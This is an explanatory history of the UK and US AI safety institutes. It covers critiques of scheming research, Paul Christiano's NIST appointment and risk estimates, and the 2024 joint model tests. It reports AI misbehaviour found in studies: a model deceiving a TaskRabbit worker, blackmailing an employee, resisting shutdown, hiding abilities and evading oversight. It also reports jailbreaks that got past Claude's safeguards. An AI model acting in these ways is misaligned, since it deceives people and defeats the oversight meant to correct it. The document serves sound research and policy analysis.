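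Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming had similar weaknesses, including its reliance on anecdotes. One of the best known, from ARC Evals' early tests, is the story of GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker. Summerfield's group pointed out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also found that many studies lacked a proper control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That might show that models can hide their abilities, but it might equally show that they follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model could simply have been playing badly.

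Their third criticism was that researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In some studies, researchers gave a model contradictory instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and treated its failure to shut down as a warning sign. Summerfield and colleagues imagined a model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better, which might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

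Finally, they objected to language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good evidence. They compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime. They did not deny that AI might scheme or that this could be disastrous, and they wanted better evidence for that reason.

The paper also criticizes the alignment community. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that a small, tight-knit group with overlapping authorship had produced most of the research, and that its members' sincere worries made them prone to over-interpret what they saw. They questioned role-playing scenarios including Apollo's stock-trading experiment, which the Taskforce had presented at Bletchley.

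### The replies from alignment researchers

One researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, including the need for control conditions. But he thought how much controls matter depends on a study's purpose. Researchers need good controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, because almost any model will misbehave if told to. One clear example may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated. And if a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, a single violation refutes the claim, however contrived the situation.

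This is a good defence of studies that only report an isolated failure, but not of those that present a failure as evidence of how models usually behave. The same researcher complained that *Lessons from a Chimp* had unfairly treated an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee who was having an affair. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's researchers "admit" in their supplementary material that they had put strong pressure on the model. He replied that Anthropic's researchers had made clear throughout that the experiment was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

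The sharpest disagreement was over whether to describe models as having beliefs and desires. He argued that the comparison with an actor supports such language. Even if a model only plays characters, the character that users normally meet is a helpful assistant, and what that assistant "wants" affects whether it is safe. Another respondent added that deception cannot be defined without mental states, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you do not believe yourself. Summerfield and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking researchers to show that a model held an accurate picture of the facts before calling its false statements deceptive.

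Some defenders of early, informal research argue that catastrophic risks may require action before the evidence is complete. *Position* (2026), a later paper with similar criticisms of misalignment research, accepts that acting on uncertain evidence is sometimes right, but objects to describing such evidence as settled. Summerfield and colleagues conceded that waiting for every possible control could make a study obsolete, since models improve every few months. But they thought the field had put too much emphasis on speed.

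There is little public evidence that this was a quarrel between the institute's psychologists and its alignment researchers. Most of the studies under criticism came from outside the institute, and Summerfield and colleagues thanked Irving, among others, for comments on a draft. Their paper does show that the institute's staff held different views about evidence. Some were building safety cases for dangers that nobody had yet observed, while others wanted proof that the existing warnings had been interpreted correctly.

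The institute continued to look for misaligned behaviour after the paper appeared. In its 2026 sabotage study, researchers did some of what Summerfield's group had called for, such as counting how often a behaviour occurred, though they might have done so anyway. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute was also studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Summerfield's group had urged particular caution on this subject, arguing that a model's ability to tell a transcript of a test from an ordinary conversation does not show that it knows when it is being tested itself.

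### Why bias and discrimination lost ground

DSIT's founding paper of November 2023 listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy among the subjects for early evaluations. That month, the MP Greg Clark asked Matt Clifford whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). By February 2024 the institute's list no longer mentioned bias or discrimination. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry, biology, cyberattacks, agents and safeguards.

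None of the titles on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination either. Titles are a crude guide to content, and the institute has not ignored social harms. It has studied AI's effects on voters and on workers' productivity, and offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on the safety of AI in society. AISI also describes research into which groups are most at risk from the use of advanced AI, and these could include victims of discrimination. But it has published no work on bias as large as the persuasion experiments.

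Summerfield's appointment is an unlikely cause. Hogarth announced it in the same report as the shorter list, so Summerfield had hardly had time to change the institute's priorities. His methods would also have suited the subject. For example, a researcher could give a model thousands of pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the model's recommendations.

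Chowdhury's departure is a more plausible cause of the change in the list. The institute favoured risks that its staff or partners knew how to test, and it had just lost its best-known specialist in machine learning ethics. But it still had the Collective Intelligence Project as a partner, and no public document links her departure to the change.

The government had been inclined to leave bias to others since before the Bletchley summit, although Clifford told MPs that the summit had discussed it. DSIT wanted the institute to do research that others could not or did not do, and it named several British organisations that already worked on AI's effects on society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. After that, managers who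 wanted to prioritise bias would have had to contradict a public instruction.

Critics who wanted social harms tested first, including The Citizens in their investigation for Byline Times, objected to putting speculative dangers ahead of harm that AI was already causing. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, came close to conceding their premise in her foreword to the founding paper, where she wrote that some risks already harmed people while the existence of others was "more contentious". Starting with social harms would also have let evaluators check their tests against real cases, which don't exist for loss of control. The usual answer is that a biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could respond, whereas courts and regulators can correct discrimination afterwards. That justifies testing for biological risks first, but not leaving out bias altogether. Clifford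 himself told the committee that he rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks.

The timing and the 2025 instruction both suggest that ministers' choices mattered more than the change of staff. The institute probably kept studying persuasion because it also counted as a security problem. The founding paper had listed it both as a social harm and as something malicious people might exploit. In May 2026 The New York Times named the manipulation of human behaviour as one of the institute's main concerns, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

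## Paul Christiano's appointment and the reported objections at NIST

Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. He had already advised the UK Taskforce. Most critics of the alignment community's influence there were outsiders, including journalists, academics and members of the House of Lords. In the US, by contrast, a news site reported a month before the appointment became official that NIST's own scientists were threatening to resign over it. The report relied on anonymous sources, and there is no documented resignation.

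### Career before government

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. In *Paul Christiano*, METR credits him with leading the research on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early paper on learning from human feedback. In this method, a second model learns from people's comparisons of outputs to predict which ones they would prefer, so people don't have to judge every output.

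After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work. On his website, he describes its current research as "white-box analysis of neural networks", which means studying the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. ARC also started the evaluation project that tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication and later became METR. Christiano was a technical adviser to METR and sat on its board, but is no longer affiliated with it.

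He also had a formal role at Anthropic, whose models the US institute would soon be testing. In 2023 the company named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. He stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job, which removed the most direct conflict of interest. The press report about the objections to him had not mentioned this conflict.

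### What he had said about catastrophe

Christiano's critics often reduced his views to one number. An Ars Technica article, reposted on NewsBlur, introduced him as known for predicting a "50 percent chance" that AI development could end in doom. The figure came from a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, in which he gave two estimates. He thought there was "something like a 10–20 percent chance of AI takeover" in which humans die, and he said the overall risk was maybe closer to "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level.

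The larger figure covers much more than AI killing people, and it assumes that human-level AI is built. Christiano thought some listeners had misunderstood him, and he published a breakdown on LessWrong, a forum popular with the alignment community. He gave a 46% probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future within 10 years of building powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.

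| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but more advanced AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

AI takeover therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the total. Christiano also thought AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He put the chance that most humans would die within the ten years, from any cause, at 20%.

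Christiano described these figures as best guesses that changed from day to day and told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that only the first 15% had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. In a reply to a reader, he put the same risk at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He also had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the problem was real and hard to fix or that it was not.

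Ars Technica reported most of this further down its article, but the short version, "a 50 percent chance of doom," is misleading because it sounds like a forecast about the technology Christiano would be testing. More than half of his 46% came from events such as wars and bad political choices, which no test of an AI model could measure.

### What VentureBeat reported

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST was facing an "internal crisis" over Christiano's expected appointment. Some of the story's claims were better supported than others.

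| Claim | Basis given in the story | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign | At least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" | No documented resignation |
| Officials had rushed the hire, and nobody knew of it until that day | One of those sources | No public confirmation or denial |
| The appointment came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | "Said to", with no source specified | Raimondo announced it, along with four others |
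| Employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity | No source specified | No named employee came forward in the later coverage |

VentureBeat did not say whether its sources worked at NIST. They may have been NIST scientists whose identities it was protecting, or people elsewhere who had heard about the dispute. VentureBeat also did not say how many staff members had threatened to leave. The number could have been two or 20, though the word "crisis" suggests more than two.

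Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not responded to VentureBeat's requests for comment when it published. In April, Ars Technica found no public statements by NIST staff suggesting that they might step down, and could not immediately reach Christiano. It noted that the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing.

The lack of visible resignations is only weak evidence against the story. People sometimes threaten to resign hoping to stop a decision, then stay when they fail, and those who leave a government laboratory rarely explain why in public. But the lack of resignations does make it less likely that a large group of scientists left over the appointment, since that would have been hard to hide from reporters already looking for it.

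Raimondo's role is also unclear. Her name on the press release shows that she approved Christiano's appointment, but not that she chose him herself or overruled anyone at NIST.

### Why measurement scientists might object

VentureBeat quoted no NIST scientists, so the objectors' reasoning is mostly unknown. Given the work NIST does, there may be a better argument against the appointment than a general dislike of effective altruists.

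NIST lists its core competencies as measurement science, "rigorous traceability", and the development and use of standards. A measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference, with a known uncertainty at each step. An inspector might check a shop's scales against a reference weight, which a laboratory has checked against a more accurate one, and so on up to the national standard for the kilogram. If two shops' scales disagree, anyone can find out which is wrong and by how much.

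In early 2024 no comparable measurement standards existed for dangerous abilities in AI models. ARC's finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself was useful, but there was no unit for the ability to replicate and no reference model that other laboratories could use to check their tests. The result also depended on how hard the testers had tried to get the best out of the model, and a weighing laboratory would consider its scales faulty if their readings depended on the user.

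Researchers in other fields can check their predictions against events. For example, NIST's fire scientists can burn a furnished room to see whether their model of the fire was right. Nobody can check predictions about an AI takeover this way, so a badly designed test for that risk might go uncorrected for years.

NIST would also have risked its credibility. It has little power to compel anyone, and companies follow most of its standards voluntarily because they trust its work. If it published AI test results that turned out to reflect the testers' worries, people might also doubt its measurements in unrelated fields.

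Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, similarly told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and that evaluating general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was "uncharted territory". He said he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, and he wanted the institute to use NIST's strengths without trying to remake its mission.

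This is a serious argument, but it applies to the institute's assignment more than to Christiano. Any head of AI safety would have had to work without settled measures. NIST had already published guidance on subjects it could not measure the way it measures weights, including cybersecurity and, in January 2023, the risks of AI. Somebody also has to make the first crude measurements before there can be a standard. NIST's director said the new leaders would help to "establish" a measurement science for safe AI, which suggests she did not think one existed yet.

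The argument is also stronger for some tests than for others. Specialists can agree on whether a model has correctly explained a step in making a chemical weapon, even if they disagree about how much the explanation would help a terrorist. They agree much less on what would count as a sign that a model might escape human control.

### Beliefs, associations and procedure

Reports of the dispute tended to conflate three complaints about Christiano, each of which needs its own evidence: that he held unscientific beliefs, that he had the wrong associates, and that the Commerce Department had hired him improperly.

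The coverage named people who shared the complaint about Christiano's beliefs, but none of them worked at NIST. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute after Google fired her from its AI ethics team, accused him of inventing his probabilities at random. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that NIST gained nothing by including "doomsday scenarios" in its research. She argued that the real danger lay in how people use technology, and not in anything it might do by itself.

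Gebru had a point, since Christiano denied having "some kind of calibrated model" behind the numbers. That admission would have sounded worse at NIST, where scientists calibrate instruments, than it did on an internet forum. But he was not proposing that NIST adopt his estimates. ARC's reassuring finding on GPT-4 also suggests that he could keep his fears separate from his results, since he founded ARC and thought an AI takeover quite possible.

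Beliefs can still affect how a person designs tests. Before he joined the institute, Christiano wrote that there was a "much larger risk from underestimating model capabilities" than from causing an accident during an evaluation. Someone who thinks this will test a model hard to find out what it can do and will be slow to accept a reassuring result. Security officials would probably approve, but a measurement scientist might worry that a tester who fears one kind of error more than the other will produce biased results over time.

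"Doomer", a common label for people who expect AI to end in disaster, also suggests more extreme policies than Christiano supported at the time. In October 2023 he wrote that the current risk was low enough for companies to continue developing AI if they had "a sufficiently good plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk". He favoured both regulation and responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to having specific protections in place before it builds or releases more dangerous models. He thought a good scaling policy would make a pause more likely if the protections were not ready in time, but would not remove all the risk.

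Bender mainly criticized the government. She blamed the president's executive order on AI for directing NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios", and called this the underlying problem that had led to Christiano's appointment. If she was right, the appointment resulted from the institute's priorities, and a different head of AI safety would have received much the same instructions.

The second complaint was about Christiano's associations. VentureBeat described him as known for his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, but did not say what the ties were. The British press had been more specific in 2023, when it reported on his advice to Open Philanthropy. People who share funders and friends may also share blind spots, and may think first of one another for jobs and contracts. This could be a problem even if all of them are honest and Christiano's own opinions were moderate. It is hard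 to test, because almost everyone who had evaluated the newest models by early 2024 had worked either at an AI company or at a nonprofit with similar ties.

VentureBeat linked the appointment to an earlier dispute over planned NIST research grants connected with the new institute. In mid-December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about the grants. Politico, as quoted by VentureBeat, reported that they "chastised the agency for a lack of transparency" and for not announcing a competitive process. The dispute centred on a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that VentureBeat described as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. RAND was also one of the UK Taskforce's first partners.

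The letter came about three months before the story about Christiano and did not concern him. According to Politico, the lawmakers objected to how NIST was awarding money, which would have been a fair complaint whatever RAND's researchers believed. The letter is therefore poor evidence that effective altruists were taking over the institute. It better supports the third complaint, about procedure, because lawmakers from both parties openly said that the institute's managers had been avoiding open competition.

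That third complaint may be the most serious, but it has the least evidence behind it. VentureBeat called Christiano's post "non-political". Civil servants generally expect officials to fill such posts on merit after a proper search, while a cabinet secretary can choose political appointees much more freely. If Raimondo did choose Christiano herself and have his appointment rushed through, NIST's scientists could reasonably have objected even if they thought him the best candidate. But only one anonymous source said that the process was rushed. The same source's complaint that nobody had known about the hire is weak, since employers usually keep an appointment confidential until it is settled. It would matter more if NIST's own managers had not been told, but the story did not say that.

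### The case for hiring him quickly

Kaushik also made the best-known argument in Christiano's favour, that he was "extremely qualified" to work on the problems the president's order had assigned to NIST and the institute. These included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI.

Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, had founded the organisation that tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. Very few people outside the AI companies had comparable experience in early 2024. He was not a chemist, a biologist or a weapons expert, but the US government already employed many such specialists, and the institute could borrow them from other departments. It was much harder to find someone who knew how to discover what an unfamiliar AI model could do.

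His earlier research was useful too. He had helped to develop the technique of training models with human feedback, which companies use to make their models refuse dangerous requests, so he would have a good idea of how such training could fail. He also knew people at the companies. The institute had no power to demand access to a model, so it may have helped that developers had already trusted his organisation with access.

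Kaushik argued on X that if the institute could recruit someone quickly, this "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the order's "aggressive timelines" required it. A long search would have used up time the institute needed for its work, and candidates with this experience could earn far more in industry. These are good reasons to hire quickly, but Commerce could still have told NIST's scientists what it was doing and why. That would have taken little time and might have avoided some of the anger.

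Kaushik did not think Christiano's qualifications settled the matter. He told VentureBeat that if the appointment made NIST's "superstar scientists" quit, he hoped Raimondo would consider what she would lose and "reconsider her choice". He did not confirm the reported threats to quit, and wrote elsewhere that they would be serious "if true".

### The job he was given

Raimondo announced the appointment on 16 April 2024. The Commerce Department said Christiano would design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, "focusing on model evaluations for capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and on measures to make models safer and more secure. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a staff page created the next day, lists the same duties.

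The job description mentions extinction, takeover and alignment only in its account of his earlier career. Its emphasis on national security fits the president's order and Kaushik's defence of the appointment much better than it fits Christiano's reputation. It also partly addresses Bender's criticism, because testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon is a way of studying what people might do with technology. The wording was broad enough to allow tests of autonomous behaviour too, since a model that could copy itself across computer networks would concern security agencies. The description shows that his superiors had not publicly asked him to pursue the subject his critics feared, though it can't show how he used the freedom it gave him.

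### A gradual departure

Christiano did not leave government over the controversy, and no exact date for his departure is on record. He writes on his website that he was technical lead at both the US AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he stayed in a senior technical post after the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025. A Biden cabinet secretary had appointed him, and the Trump administration could have removed him. Its decision to keep him suggests that its officials found him useful, whatever they thought of his views on AI takeover.

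His role there then became part-time, or at least less central. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a biography from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes him as a technical adviser to the center and refers to his leadership of ARC in the past tense. He later returned to ARC as its executive director while remaining an adviser to the center. None of these biographies gives a date or reason for his giving up the technical lead's job.

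In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the for-profit company. He was still a senior technical adviser to the US center, which tested OpenAI's models. To address the conflict of interest, he agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters at the center and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

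This arrangement is rightly stricter than one covering OpenAI alone, because an OpenAI board member should not see unpublished test results for a competitor's model either. It also means that he could no longer do the work Raimondo had hired him for. In practice, his influence on the center's tests ended by then at the latest, although he kept his title.

His public warnings became more urgent in the same period. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He argued that AI might soon do AI research without human help and so improve very rapidly. He also thought that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible could motivate them to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents showed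 this was more than a theoretical worry. As with his 2023 estimates, he said the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which had no calendar dates and applied to the years after someone builds powerful AI. But he clearly now expected the danger sooner. In 2023 he had given a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would ever take over, and he now gave a 15% chance of a loss of control within three years.

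By November he sounded even more worried, telling Patel (2026) in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano had been influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. The headline presented his comparison as an estimate of "about 10%", much as the press had reported "maybe" 50-50 as 50% two years earlier.

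He had also changed his mind about slowing down. He told Patel that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which Constantin reported might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, he argued, an adversary could steal the methods and pull ahead just when American companies needed to slow down for safety. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, and conceded that few people shared his view. Christiano did not hold these opinions when he was up for the NIST post in 2024, and when he did hold them, he no longer worked on the center's evaluations. If he had held them in 2024, the scientists' reported fears would have been easier to understand.

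## What the US institute tested in 2024 under its mixed leadership

In early 2024, Commerce Secretary Raimondo named seven people to lead the US institute. Christiano was the only one known for alignment research. By the end of that year, the institute had published tests of two AI models, which it ran with the UK institute, and a draft guide on preventing misuse. Most of the risks covered by the tests and the guide had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

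### The rest of the team

Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had been an economic policy adviser to Biden. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on the executive order from the beginning. The order's influence therefore partly overlaps with that of the institute's staff.

Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, came from NIST itself, where she had led work on the AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's voluntary guide to AI risks. Raimondo announced her appointment and Kelly's in February, two months before the others.

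Four people joined the leadership with Christiano in April. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, came from a University of Southern California research institute and had earlier managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was a Stanford political theorist who wrote about the ethics of technology. Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had worked on AI policy at the White House. Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from another part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described Christiano's post as the most technical of the five.

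The backgrounds of the people who ran the tests are harder to trace. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes them only as "expert engineers, scientists, and subject matter specialists" from the two institutes, so it does not show how many had worked at AI companies or in NIST's laboratories. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lent experts for the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security lent experts for the biology tests.

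### What the executive order had already required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are models that could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation.

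The order gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, until late July 2024 (270 days) to produce several documents, including guidelines for red-teaming and a generative AI supplement to Tabassi's framework. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had to build its own tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats.

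Companies had to report the results of their own red-teaming to the government. Until NIST's guidance was ready, these reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Commerce could set the computing threshold above which models were covered. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

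NIST's instructions required it to write guidance and develop benchmarks, but not to test companies' models itself. Biden requested such tests in a national security memorandum he signed on 24 October 2024, which The American Presidency Project reproduces as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two models before their release, covering cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities. By then, the institutes had already tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had released two days before the signing.

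### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), published on 19 November, covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The second (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), published on 18 December, covered the same subjects except safeguards. For each model, the institutes ran separate tests and gave the developer their initial findings before release. Both models are long out of date, and their scores now matter mainly as a record of what the institutes chose to measure.

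The institutes ran the same tests on older models for comparison. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison group.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
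| UK: cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the cyber tests, a model passed a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded. The US challenges came from professional hacking competitions, which had recorded how long the fastest human team took on each one. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

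Many of these differences are only a few tasks. On the US cyber challenges, o1's ten-point lead means 18 solved instead of 14. The UK institute scored the same upgraded Sonnet at 36% on apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% in December. The November report included 14 tasks at this level and the December report 13. Those percentages match five successes out of 14 and six out of 13, so one extra success and one fewer task could explain the whole change.

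The machine learning test had nine problems, such as training a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. Sonnet scored higher than its June version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The UK institute set harder machine learning problems, including one that would take an expert about six hours, and Sonnet succeeded in 5% of attempts.

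For biology, the US institute used five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research skills. Sonnet did worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and, when given sequence-analysis software, slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 did worse than the experts on four of the five sets, but matched them on cloning when the testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts.

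When testing o1, the institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format made the questions too easy. Staff rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer, and scores generally fell. Some of the new errors were small. In one case, the institute marked o1 wrong for giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379. The UK institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

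Anthropic's safeguards for Sonnet performed badly in the tests. A UK team reused an attack it had designed for the June version, without adapting it. The new model complied with 78% of a set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98% in at least one of five tries. On harmful tasks that required the model to use tools, a simple template raised its compliance from 13% to 84%. In the US institute's tests, 98% of answers scored 1 out of 5 for helpfulness when no attack was used. With each of the four attacks the institute tried, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5.

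The joint reports list many limits on the testing. The institutes had access to each model for a short time, spent much less on a task than a human expert would have cost, and tried few ways of organising the model's work, so later users could probably get better results from it. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, which may be why the institutes did not test its safeguards, though neither gave a reason. In both reports, the institutes warn that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's own safety report on o1 mentions the tests but leaves out the findings.

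### Where the methods came from

The US institute mostly adapted existing tests. Researchers at Stanford had built the cyber benchmark, and the biology and machine learning ones were also public. An OpenAI evaluation inspired the scoring of the machine learning tests. The UK institute contributed Inspect, its free testing software, and one of the attacks on Sonnet's safeguards. Adapting existing tests was a sensible way for a new body to start, although models may have memorised the answers to public ones. The UK institute had 32 private cyber tasks to compare with its 15 public ones.

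The safeguard test shows how far such work still was from NIST's usual standards of measurement. The US institute scored thousands of answers using a version of Sonnet that Anthropic had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The grading instructions came from StrongREJECT, a method whose lead author, Alexandra Souly, later co-wrote the UK institute's sabotage study. Staff scored 50 answers by hand and adjusted the grader to match their scores more closely. After the adjustments, it gave the same score as staff in 32 cases and came within one point in 47.

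That is fairly good agreement, but the staff had tuned the grader on the same 50 answers, so it might do worse on new ones. They had also scored the answers by intuition, without written criteria. The institute disclosed this in an appendix, so other laboratories can see what they would have to change.

NIST's traditional concern with measurement is easier to see in a pilot exercise that the US institute ran with its British and Singaporean counterparts in October and November 2024. The three bodies tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. They knew that the first two tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but NIST explained that the main aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, not to produce new findings about the model. The exercise had little to do with catastrophic risk.

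In May 2024 NIST also launched a broader testing programme called ARIA, which it said would study AI's effects on people and society as well as its accuracy. The joint tests of Sonnet and o1 included nothing similar.

### The draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024, the month of the order's deadline. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for companies that build these models.

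A company starts by writing "threat profiles". Each one specifies who might misuse a model, which of its abilities they would need and what they would do with them. The company then estimates how much the model would add to the tools such people already have, and sets a level of risk that it will not accept. Before training a new model, it predicts what the model will be able to do by comparing it with earlier ones. If thieves could steal the model and the resulting risk would be too high, the company should change its plans or halt development until its security is good enough. Before release, it tests the model's abilities and has independent experts attack the safeguards. After release, it watches for misuse and publishes regular reports.

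The draft's basic structure comes from Tabassi's framework, which was meant to help any organisation "map, measure, manage, and govern" the risks of any kind of AI. Much of the more specific advice resembles AI companies' responsible scaling policies. For its threat profiles, the draft cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming.

Christiano had publicly supported such policies in 2023, so the guidance fits his views. The guidance also cites METR on how much a model's performance can improve after training, and advises companies to allow for attackers who put more effort into improving it than the testers did. He had made a similar point about the danger of underestimating models. But the companies' policies were public, and anyone writing guidance for these companies in 2024 would have read them, so the resemblance is weak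 evidence that he shaped the text.

But the draft leaves out alignment, Christiano's field. It also omits accidents, bias, discrimination and false statements by models. The order had warned of models that evade human control through deception, whereas the draft lists the risk that people will misuse models to "aid deception and obfuscation". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the alignment community, welcomed the draft in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

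More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society sent comments on the draft. The institute issued a revised version in January 2025 and invited further comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

### What Christiano may have changed

The joint tests can be compared with the risks named in the order.

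| Subject | Named in the 2023 order? | In the joint tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, both |
| Biology | Yes | Yes, both, though only the US results are public |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Only among the harmful requests put to Sonnet |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | Indirectly, through red-teaming | Sonnet only |
| Self-replication | Yes | No |
| Evading human control | Yes | No |
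| Software and AI development | No | Yes, both |

Any head of AI safety would almost certainly have tested models for cyberattack and biological risks, because the order named both and security agencies had experts to lend. The order had given nuclear testing to the Energy Department, which explains why the institute did none. Safeguard testing followed from the order's emphasis on red-teaming, and the UK institute already had a team testing safeguards.

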